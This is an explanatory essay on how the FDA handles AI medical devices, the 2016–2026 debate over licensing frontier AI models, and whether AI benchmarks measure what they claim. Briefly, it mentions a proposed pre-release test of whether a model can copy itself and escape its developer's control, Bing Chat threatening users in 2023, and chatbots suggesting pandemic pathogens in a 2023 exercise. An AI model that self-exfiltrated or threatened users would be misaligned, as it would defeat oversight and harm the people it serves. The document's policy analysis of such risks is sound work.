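The FDA asks for less evidence for most medical devices than for drugs. Companies must normally provide clinical evidence for high-risk devices, such as heart valves. For most others, they can use a route called 510(k), which requires them to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older device may have reached the market without a clinical trial.

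Most AI devices have come through this route. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for public evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched the medical literature for each device by name, and used trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages to look for publications from those trials.

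| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial of patient outcomes, such as death or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate. Three more measured outcomes such as workflow. Only 9 trials had more than 500 participants, and companies sponsored 32 of them. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only 3 of the trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe the trials as prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, but they class 4 as retrospective in their breakdown.

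The count of three is probably too low, because companies may have run studies that they never registered or published, and some of the FDA's summaries were not available in full. Makers of X-ray equipment do not normally have to show that it lengthens lives either, and Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of devices without AI, so they could not say whether AI devices are unusual.

The claim that drugs need proof of clinical impact also overstates their contrast with AI devices, since the FDA approves so many drugs on surrogates. The evidence behind a drug surrogate is usually better, though. In a cholesterol trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a treatment and follow what happens to them. A developer can measure an AI device's accuracy on stored scans without finding out whether doctors act on its results or patients benefit.

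How well accuracy predicts benefit to patients depends on what the device does. Accuracy is a fairly good surrogate for a device that detects broken wrists, because doctors already know how to treat them. It is harder to interpret in cancer screening. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists in the usual way. The AI-supported readings found 244 cancers and the usual readings found 203. These counts don't show how many of the extra cancers would have been fatal and how many would never have caused symptoms.

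Accuracy can also fall once hospitals start using a tool. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a sepsis warning system made by Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software. An outside evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. The case shows why a developer's own figures need checking, but it isn't evidence that the FDA's tests failed, because the system had not gone through FDA review.

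The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 authorised AI devices, of which 60 (about 6%) had been recalled. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The recall rate is at best a rough guide to problems with authorised devices, because a recall can be for a minor fault and errors that nobody notices don't lead to recalls.

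### Examining an AI device like a doctor

Generative AI makes the FDA's task harder. Whereas a scan-reading program takes one kind of input and gives a limited set of answers, a medical chatbot can be asked almost anything, may answer the same question differently on different days, and may change when its supplier updates the underlying model. In September 2026 MedTech Dive quoted a government spokesperson as saying that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts one, cleared in December 2025 for the company UpDoc. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, says the device uses a language model to talk to the patient but a fixed protocol to make the decisions, which may be why officials do not count it.

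On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. It is neither guidance nor draft guidance, and it does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

The paper first sorts devices by risk, based on how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. According to Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, although both only provide information. A device that prescribed antibiotics by itself for a confirmed throat infection would rank below one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A company could not lower its device's ranking just by adding "talk to your doctor".

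The FDA suggests testing these devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards test doctors. Examiners cannot put every possible case to a student, so they test a sample of knowledge and skills and then supervise the new doctor's work. Device testing would start with benchmarks, whose scores would be surrogates for safe care. Innolitics lists ten areas the benchmarks could cover, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and performing equally well for patients with different accents and levels of literacy. A device could fail by refusing too many reasonable questions or by sending everyone to hospital. Companies would have to test the finished product, including its instructions and safeguards, not just the general-purpose model inside it.

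Since a device could do well on benchmarks and badly with patients, the FDA would also want what it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five ways to do this:

- running the device on records of past patients
- running it alongside real care while hiding its answers from the staff
- testing it on actors trained to play patients
- having clinicians judge its answers in real cases
- a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

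Riskier devices would need stronger evidence, and not every device would need a prospective study.

The agency also has to choose a pass mark. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the paper suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". A device that only matched the median would perform worse than about half of clinicians, though it might still help a patient who cannot see one.

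The number of test cases matters too. If a device made no dangerous error in 300 conversations, its true error rate could be about 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100,000 conversations a month would include about 1,000 dangerous errors. Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, expects in *Regulating a Moving Target* that sample size and statistical analysis will be the main difficulty with clinical confirmation. Lenz also points out that the paper does not discuss how developers should specify what a device with such varied output is meant to do. Developers need that specification to derive a pass mark.

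Businesses and medical groups sent hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported ranking devices by independence and consequences but wanted clearer criteria, because two companies could rank similar devices differently. It objected to the word "competency", which suggests a general ability that the tests might not establish, and preferred to test each device on the tasks it is sold to perform. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that medical providers wanted developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported that some lawyers doubted whether the FDA has authority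 over devices that can do a doctor's job.

The paper's most consequential suggestion is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before approval if companies monitored their devices more closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a device on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything, while continuous monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics would profit from an easier route to market, but its point about changing software is sound, because a trial of one version may be weak evidence about a later one.

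However, monitoring helps only if it detects the harm. Doctors who prescribed encainide watched their patients and still missed the harm because they had no comparison group. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered to make this trade for other devices before but has been reluctant to do it in practice.

### The pilot

The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale through a pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected companies offer digital devices to patients before the agency has authorised them. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits the pilot to devices without potential for serious risk, used under a clinician's supervision for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain, depression or anxiety. The care must also fall under a new Medicare payment programme. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas.

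The FDA (2026) announced in July that the pilot's first participant was Dexcom, a glucose sensor company. The pilot also includes generative AI, such as Limbic's voice agent, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone (MedTech Dive).

The FDA asks applicants to provide data showing that the device is adequately safe and to show a "reasonable expectation" that it could help patients. Applicants also have to propose performance goals, a statistical plan and regular reports on harm. These conditions are much stricter than those under which Merrell handed out thalidomide. But the FDA may agree not to enforce its rules on ethical review and on informed consent, a safeguard that Congress added for drug trials after thalidomide.

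Officials argue that the pilot will give patients earlier access to useful technology and show how it performs in ordinary care. Unnamed supporters also cite the shortage of clinicians and the risk that software will be out of date by the end of a long trial, according to Yesil Science's blog post *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026). Unnamed critics quoted in the post object that the companies largely set their own safety limits, and that patients could receive false medical advice before anyone notices.

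The design of the data collection may matter more than either argument. Many people with depression improve without treatment, so a rise in the average mood of Limbic's patients would not show that the voice agent helped them. The FDA's list of what applicants should submit does not mention a comparison group. The agency expects companies to eventually apply for authorisation using the pilot's data and plans to discuss a timetable with each one, but it has published no deadline.

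## The case for waiting and the case for licensing AI now, 2016 to 2026

The FDA reviews AI only as part of a medical device. For about ten years, people have proposed that an agency review other powerful AI before release, and critics have answered that no agency would know what to test for.

### From algorithms to frontier models

*An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by Andrew Tutt, a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, was an early and detailed proposal to bar companies from selling certain algorithms until a federal agency had found them safe and effective for their intended use. The agency would also have to be satisfied with the precautions against misuse. Most software would be exempt. Tutt sorted algorithms into five types, from fixed lists of instructions to programs that can improve themselves, and suggested close review for only the most opaque and dangerous.

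Some of the tests would have been easy to specify. A self-driving car might have to show, with 95% confidence, that it has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a limit based on the risk on American roads in 2012. The endpoint is clear and the statistics are standard, but even a car with no fatal accidents would need to drive about 265 million miles to pass.

Tutt expected critics to say that it was too soon to regulate AI. He replied that AI was advancing so fast that regulation could go from too early to too late with almost no time in between. He also pointed to the FDA's history, in which Congress had repeatedly waited for a disaster before expanding the agency's powers. That history only partly supports this second argument. An earlier law would probably have prevented the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, but a stronger law in the 1950s might not have stopped thalidomide,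 because routine tests did not cover birth defects.

In 2023 the debate moved to general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. On 16 May, in testimony quoted by the AI Now Institute, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted independent audits and specific tests for models to pass before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Carpenter and Ezell report that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh the risks and benefits of large releases.

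*Frontier AI Regulation* (Markus Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023) proposed a government licence for releasing a frontier model widely, and possibly another for developing one. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) explains that the second licence might be needed because someone could steal an unreleased model, or the developer could use it privately. A failed drug that stays in a company's storeroom harms nobody, so drug regulators have had little need for such a rule.

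In December 2023 Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed a fuller scheme in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale*, after interviewing 20 experts. They compared foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. Developers would have to prove a model safe before putting it on the market, and outside auditors would check the evidence. Some high-risk uses would need a second approval. Stein and Dunlop wanted a regulator funded like Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had more than 1,000 staff. They conceded that the risks were not fully clear and that risk modelling was "poor or non-existent".

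### The case for waiting

Critics of licensing start from that concession. In 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington, discussed two frontier models that the US government had recently held back. Anthropic's Claude Fable had been offline for weeks because of export controls, and OpenAI had delayed ChatGPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Cato argued that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or "what would make them safe enough to release".

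Guha and colleagues, lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford University, explain why a standard is hard to write. A crash test is useful because engineers know roughly how cars crash. The developer of a foundation model does not know everything that people will do with it, so a regulator would have to set a pass mark without that knowledge.

The regulator would also need to know what people could do without the model. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic, and the chatbots suggested four possible pathogens and ways to obtain them. Guha and colleagues found much the same information by browsing Wikipedia. They suggest that governments might prevent more harm by controlling laboratories and suppliers. Their comparison covers only written information from a 2023 chatbot,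 so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026, which can carry out long tasks. But it shows that a test of a model's answers needs a comparison group to measure how much danger the model adds.

A licence based on a poor test could also give false reassurance. The AI Now Institute, which sees some merit in the FDA model, warns of "check-box certification". Something like this happened with Panalba. After the FDA tried to remove the drug, the agency's own batch certificates counted in Upjohn's favour.

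Another fear is that a law would keep requiring today's tests after they become outdated. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates this with a fictional conversation at an AI company. A safety researcher wants more time to investigate a worrying model, and a manager replies that the safety team's job is to get models through the legally required checks, which everyone knows are out of date.

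Congress avoided the worst of this problem in 1938 by not naming particular tests, but the FDA could still fall behind the science, and with pharmacokinetics it fell 40 years behind. A similar delay in AI would span many generations of models.

Models also change after release. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), point out that companies update AI systems every week or even every day, so an audit could be obsolete before it is finished. A licensing agency would have to decide which updates need a new licence. Guha and colleagues describe the FDA's partial solution for medical devices, which lets a company set out limited future changes in its application so that the original approval covers them. This works better for a program that reads one kind of scan than for a general-purpose model whose abilities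 may change in ways the developer did not plan.

Thierer and Chilson also expect regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Dick Durbin called it "historic" that companies were asking for regulation. Thierer and Chilson see a danger in such requests, because established companies that help write the rules can raise their rivals' costs. Guha and colleagues make a similar argument from the drug industry, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $1.141 billion, which only large companies can easily pay.

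The FDA stood up to large companies over thalidomide and Panalba, but for its review of old drugs it could call on outside specialists through the National Academy of Sciences. An AI regulator might lack such help because, as the Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges, much of the expertise is inside the companies. University researchers are not fully independent of those companies either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a 2020 paper by Abdalla and Abdalla, which found that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them.

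An agency without clear standards could also refuse a model for political reasons. The Cato Institute raises this danger, but it considers the US government's informal handling of models in 2026 worse in some ways than a formal licence. Under a formal system, officials would have to publish their reasons, and companies could appeal. The 1938 Act gave drug companies much of this protection before clinical testing was mature. Such rules would make it harder for an official to use a poor test as a pretext, though they would not make the test more accurate.

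Thierer and Chilson returned to the subject in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), after a White House adviser said that the government might require proof of safety before release. They argue that the FDA gets blamed when a drug hurts someone but not when patients die waiting for one. Their main example is propranolol, a beta blocker for heart disease, which the FDA approved three years after it became available in Europe. They cite estimates that delays to beta blockers led to thousands of deaths a year. The example fits the "drug lag" that Wardell described in the 1970s. But another beta blocker, practolol, injured British patients while Americans were still waiting for it.

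They also say that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to registration, whereas an AI model often lasts only 10 to 15 months. Most of the drug's time goes into research and trials, but Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's review of a standard drug application alone took a median of 10.1 months in 2018. A review that long would use up most of a model's commercial life, so an AI regulator would have to work much faster than the FDA or allow limited releases during the review.

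### The case for licensing first

Supporters of early licensing reply that good evidence may never arrive unless the law makes companies produce it. The AI Now Institute compares the AI industry with the drug industry before the FDA, when outsiders could learn little about how products worked. The FDA made companies pay for research and document it, and a field of expertise grew around the results. AI companies have reasons to keep their failures private. Casper and colleagues cite Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes threatened users in 2023. Microsoft dealt with the problem but never published a report on the cause.

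The old drug files support this argument, since the makers of Lutrexin and Panalba sold their drugs for years without a trial that satisfied the FDA. But those companies were neglecting a method that researchers had already developed. A veto over AI models could make developers run existing tests, publish more about them and give testers better access, but it might not produce a valid test for a danger that nobody knows how to measure. The FDA's guidelines for particular classes of drugs helped settle practical questions, but most came about 15 years after the efficacy law.

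The AI Now Institute adds that an AI regulator should measure benefits as well as dangers, because otherwise it cannot decide whether a risk is worth taking. A drugmaker has to claim that its drug treats a particular condition, and a trial can test that claim, but makers of general-purpose models seldom make such specific claims.

The burden of proof matters most when tests are weak, because it determines whether a missing test counts for or against release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) favours making developers argue, before they start building a model, that it will be safe to release.

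Merrell had to prove thalidomide was safe, but Kelsey still needed pharmacology to see what the company had left out. Reviewers without a comparable science of AI might refuse every model or ask arbitrary questions. Guha and colleagues warn that overly demanding requirements could work as a partial ban.

The delay over thalidomide also helped because the drug was already in use abroad, which produced evidence of its harms. Holding back a frontier model that nobody has used would produce no such evidence, so the regulator would need to learn from experiments or a limited release.

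Casper and colleagues challenge the idea that waiting is neutral. They quote a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, which argued that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. Some dangers also have no precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Nine successes alone are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, at 95% confidence.

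They also compare current calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific doubt to delay regulation. The comparison shows that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong for AI. Doctors had good data on smoking by 1965, whereas the evidence on catastrophic harm from AI is much thinner.

While a legislature waits, developers decide what to release, as drug companies did before 1938. But a legislature that acts need not begin with licences. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that help people find and study risks, and list 15 objectives for them. Disclosure and audits could serve many of these objectives without giving a regulator the power to block a release. The main reason to doubt that disclosure and audits would be enough is that companies often neglect promised studies once a product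 is on sale, as the FDA has found.

### The conditions for drug approval

Carpenter and Ezell take a position between the two sides. They identify six conditions that make drug approval possible and compare them with frontier AI in 2024.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product the regulator can define | A particular molecule | A model that developers and customers can keep modifying |
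| Companies the regulator can identify | Sponsors seek patents and file applications | A few large developers, but cheaper training could add many small ones |
| Ways to identify and measure risks | Known harms, such as liver damage, with established statistics | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Testing that outsiders can observe | Companies register drugs before human trials, and hospitals take part | Developers share little and document their tests inconsistently |
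| Development that is hard to hide | Doctors and insurers rarely deal with unapproved drugs | Large training runs need detectable amounts of computing power, but smaller projects may escape notice |
| A supportive industry and professions | A manageable number of companies, plus doctors with professional duties | Professional standards and liability rules are at an early stage |

Regulation helped create several of these conditions for drugs. The law defines what counts as a new drug and requires companies to notify the FDA before testing one on people. Carpenter and Ezell therefore do not treat the gaps in AI as permanent. A legislature could define which models a law covers, make developers register them, and give inspectors access to test records. It would also need to pay for enough inspectors. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in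 2022 and that AI developers faced no comparable oversight.

They see two obstacles as the greatest. The first is enforcing rigorous tests and limits on development and release. The second, which they call perhaps the most important, is that AI evaluation lacks the large samples and well-defined risks that drug approval depends on, because catastrophic risk has no well-established indicators. Money and legal powers can do much to improve enforcement, but better evaluation needs scientific progress, which a law can only encourage.

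A Hoover Institution paper separates rules on using AI from rules on developing it, and argues that no country can control development alone, because researchers publish their methods and anyone can buy computing power. The FDA, by contrast, can keep a drug out of American pharmacies even if another country allows it. The AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* finds the FDA's approach a better fit for particular applications than for foundation models, because nobody can list every harm that a foundation model might cause. Thierer and Chilson, who otherwise disagree with AI Now about regulation, also want regulators to judge each use of AI separately.

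Reviewing applications would be easier, but it would miss some of the dangers that led people to propose licences for frontier models, because someone who steals a model or uses one to plan an attack will not apply for approval.

### Learning through lighter rules

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could learn from registration, reporting and incident databases before they adopt a veto. They point out that drug approval developed over most of a century. Countries can also learn from each other. European drug regulators once had weaker standards than the FDA, but they moved towards American practice instead of setting off a race to the bottom.

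Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a summary of the work by Guha and colleagues, similarly recommends starting with reports of harm and independent audits, which it says would let the government learn about models and check companies' claims without a large increase in staff. The full article also suggests trying regulatory sandboxes before licensing. In a sandbox, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision before releasing it widely.

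Drug history gives mixed evidence on how much can be learned under lighter rules. Doctors' reports revealed thalidomide's nerve damage because the symptoms were unusual. They did not reveal that encainide was killing heart patients, because such patients often die suddenly anyway. Incident reports on AI would probably work the same way, and might expose a chatbot's strange behaviour but miss a small rise in successful frauds. Between 1906 and 1938, Congress also learned more about gaps in the law than about how to test drugs, and it closed those gaps only after more than 100 people had died.

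Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge that the worst harms may come before regulators have learned enough, and may be hard to recover from. The comparison with drugs is least reliable here. Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide stopped causing new injuries once people stopped taking them, and most drug disasters have harmed only the people who took the product and their children. Once a thief or developer has put a model on the internet, nobody can recall every copy, and the model may harm people who never used it.

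Drug scientists also had much more time. Fibiger ran his diphtheria trial 64 years before Congress required controlled studies, and the basic chemistry of the human body did not change in that time. AI testers study a product that developers replace every year or so.

This difference strengthens the case for acting early, since a government may not be able to correct its mistake after a first disaster. It also makes a mistaken approval more harmful, so it does not justify trusting weak tests. It mainly supports letting officials refuse a model when serious doubts remain, at least for the few models that could plausibly cause such harm.

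### Licensing in stages

A regulator can act early by starting with what it can already check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first notify the government of large training runs. As models became more capable, the government could require a risk assessment before training, and eventually its own approval. The assessment might be a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe, which nuclear plant operators already have to prepare.

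*Certified Safe* describes a full system, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs. It would cover any model whose training needs more than a set amount of computing power.

1. Before training, the developer gives the regulator details of the model, a timetable and a forecast of how its abilities will grow. The regulator authorises training after verifying the agreed safety and security measures.
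2. During training, the regulator monitors progress and writes the requirements for release. The developer plans an experiment to meet each requirement.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card. This sets out the conditions for legal use and the safety measures that must continue after release.

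The early steps depend less on unproven tests than the later steps do. An inspector doesn't need to know how to measure every danger a model poses to check whether its developer protects it from theft. The regulator could also compare the forecast with the model's actual abilities during training, and a large error would be a reason to slow down. The FDA's 1963 rules on human trials gave drug regulation a similar early check.

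The scheme's computing-power threshold may catch safe models, and Guha and colleagues warn that it may miss dangerous ones as small models improve. A developer could also use a finished model inside the company without seeking approval. The third step needs reliable experiments, which *Certified Safe* lists among the main unsolved challenges. The paper urges agencies, companies and researchers to improve their evaluation methods early, so that approval regulation can work when governments adopt it.

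## Whether AI tests measure what they claim to, 2023 to 2026

Soon after governments began discussing licences for AI, professional model testers began asking for a better science of testing. Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for dangerous behaviour, argued in *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) that evaluations, or "evals", were much more an art than a science. It worried about what would happen once a result cost a company money. A developer denied a licence might sue, as Upjohn did over the drug Panalba, and the regulator would have to defend its test in court.

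Apollo compared the field with aviation. In the early 1900s, pioneers were still trying to make aircraft fly reliably. Between about 1920 and 1950, governments and the industry agreed on basic standards. After about 1960, statistical analysis backed those standards, and aviation was what Apollo calls "ready for law", with widely accepted tests and a defined consequence for each result. Apollo thought that tests for dangerous AI capabilities were still near the beginning of this process. On the same timeline, though, US federal inspectors began certifying aircraft well before the science was mature, under the Air Commerce Act of 1926.

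Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, asked for theories that lead to testable predictions, instruments that give consistent readings, and results that hold outside the laboratory. They also wanted testers to compare their results with what happens after release and correct the tests accordingly. For example, if testers learned that users kept misapplying code that a model wrote, even though the code ran, they could start checking whether people understand the code as well as whether it works.

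They mistakenly credit the FDA that followed the 1938 Act with Harvey Wiley's "Poison Squad" experiments, in which volunteers ate suspect chemicals. Wiley, a government chemist, began the experiments in 1902, four years before the Pure Food and Drugs Act, so the experiments are an example of testing that came before regulation.

### What a benchmark is supposed to measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluators have the same kind of problem and should borrow methods from the social sciences. Researchers in a drug trial can count deaths, but an AI tester who wants to measure "reasoning" or "harmlessness" must first decide what the word means and then find tasks that represent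 it.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to score models, measure what they claim to. They searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine specialists reviewed those and kept 445. For each benchmark, the specialists recorded what its creators meant to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they claimed based on the scores.

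| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Chose some or all questions because they were easy to obtain | At least 27% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured the right thing | 53.4% |
| Compared the scores with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test | 16.0% |

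Almost half of the definitions were contested ones, for properties such as harmlessness on which researchers do not agree.

Test questions chosen because they are easy to obtain can mislead in ways that the score does not show. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score would not predict how well a model handles large, awkward numbers. They judge GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, to be a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They are more doubtful about its use as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. A regulator could make the same mistake by treating a quiz on textbook biology as a measure of whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

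The survey left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and private tests inside governments and laboratories, which a licensing regulator would be most likely to use. Most papers had only one reviewer. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement was about 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so individual percentages could be noticeably inaccurate. A benchmark may also be good even if its creators never defended it. Like Ross's 1951 estimate of uncontrolled clinical trials, the survey measures how often researchers skipped a known safeguard, not how often they reached a wrong answer.

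Researchers can also check benchmarks against each other. Across many models, scores on two tests of the same ability should correlate, and scores on tests of unrelated abilities should not. Psychologists have used these two checks, called convergent and discriminant validity, since the 1950s. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts them to 56 AI benchmarks.

### Margins of error

The basic calculation that most benchmark papers left out is easy. Suppose a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of all the similar questions that testers might have asked, the 95% margin of error is

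1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.055

or about 5.5 percentage points, so the model's true score probably lies between 74.5% and 85.5%. If a regulator required 75% and applied the usual standard of proof for drug trials, this model would not quite pass.

The formula treats questions as independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related questions, such as five about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong, so testers learn less from them than from five unrelated questions. If the results within each group of five have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average score is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times what the formula gives, and the margin of error is √3, or about 1.7, times as wide.

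| Test on which the model scores 80% | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 200 unrelated questions | ±5.5 points |
| 800 unrelated questions | ±2.8 points |
| 200 questions in 40 related groups of five | ±9.6 points |

The 200 grouped questions are worth only about 67 unrelated ones.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published guidance on such calculations. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. If the model in the example always gave the same answers, its benchmark accuracy would be 80% with no margin, but its generalised accuracy would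 still have a margin of 5.5 points. A regulator will usually need generalised accuracy, because users do not restrict themselves to the test questions. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

Keller and colleagues want evaluators to state which quantity they are estimating and what they assume. They also demonstrate a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every AI model together. They tried it on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. It often gave narrower margins of error than the usual methods, but it required extra assumptions. It also exposed some oddities in the tests. For example, in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the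 questions were for the models.

In another result, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, one involving simple tables of data and the other logical fallacies. The models were less consistent on the fallacies when they faced the same question again. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone relying on a single answer.

NIST has also drafted AI 800-2, a more procedural document on benchmark practice. Its practices are voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists their three stages as choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Princeton researchers approved of this structure and sent NIST their own findings on how reliably AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, perform over repeated runs.

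A margin of a few points is acceptable for measuring ability but far too wide for estimating the risk of rare disasters. Apollo hopes that testers in a mature field could make statements such as "the bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10000" in normal use. To show that at 95% confidence, they would need to run about 30,000 trials resembling normal use without the bad outcome occurring once.

### Questions the model has already seen

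Developers train models on collections of text that may include the test questions and their answers. This is called contamination, and Bean and colleagues consider it likely even when developers act in good faith. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 60 of 200 questions and can work out 70% of the other 140. It scores 158, or 79%, but would score only about 70% on new questions, and the margin of error does not account for this gap. Researchers can look for contamination by testing models on new questions of the same kind. When they did this for GSM8K, models scored significantly lower on the new questions.

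Developers can also spoil a test without copying any answers. If they keep the training methods that raise their score on a popular benchmark, their models gradually specialise in it.

Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and putting a distinctive string of characters in published test files, so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training. Software that generates new questions can also help. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme, AITE, that tests models on data their developers cannot see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can contribute a dataset and get back a comparison of leading models, and developers can submit models. However, secrecy means fewer outsiders can check the questions for mistakes.

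Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once scores approach the maximum. *Certified Safe* gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. GPT-2-XL, a model from before 2020, scored 32.4%, and by 2024 Google's Gemini Ultra had reached 90%, level with human experts. The launch page for a 2026 model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A regulator who sees a perfect score on a test of dangerous skills knows that the model can do everything on the test, but not how much more it can do. Testers then need a harder test, whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Drug researchers, by contrast, can still use the measure from the streptomycin trial, deaths at six months.

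### How hard testers try

Toxicologists can raise a dose until animals show damage, but AI testers have no equivalent. In a process called elicitation, they try to draw out the most a model can do by rewording the instructions, giving it tools, allowing it more attempts or training it further. They can never rule out that someone else would get more out of the same model, so a model's failure at a dangerous task is weaker evidence than a success.

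Apollo collected examples from 2023 of scores that depended on how the test was run. In one study, small changes in prompt format moved the scores of some openly available models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic found that relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1), or adding a space, could shift accuracy by about 5 points, nearly as much as the margin of error on 200 questions. Google's claim that Gemini Ultra had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU relied on a new way of combining many answers to each question. With the simpler method of taking each model's majority answer from 32 attempts, GPT-4 was still ahead.

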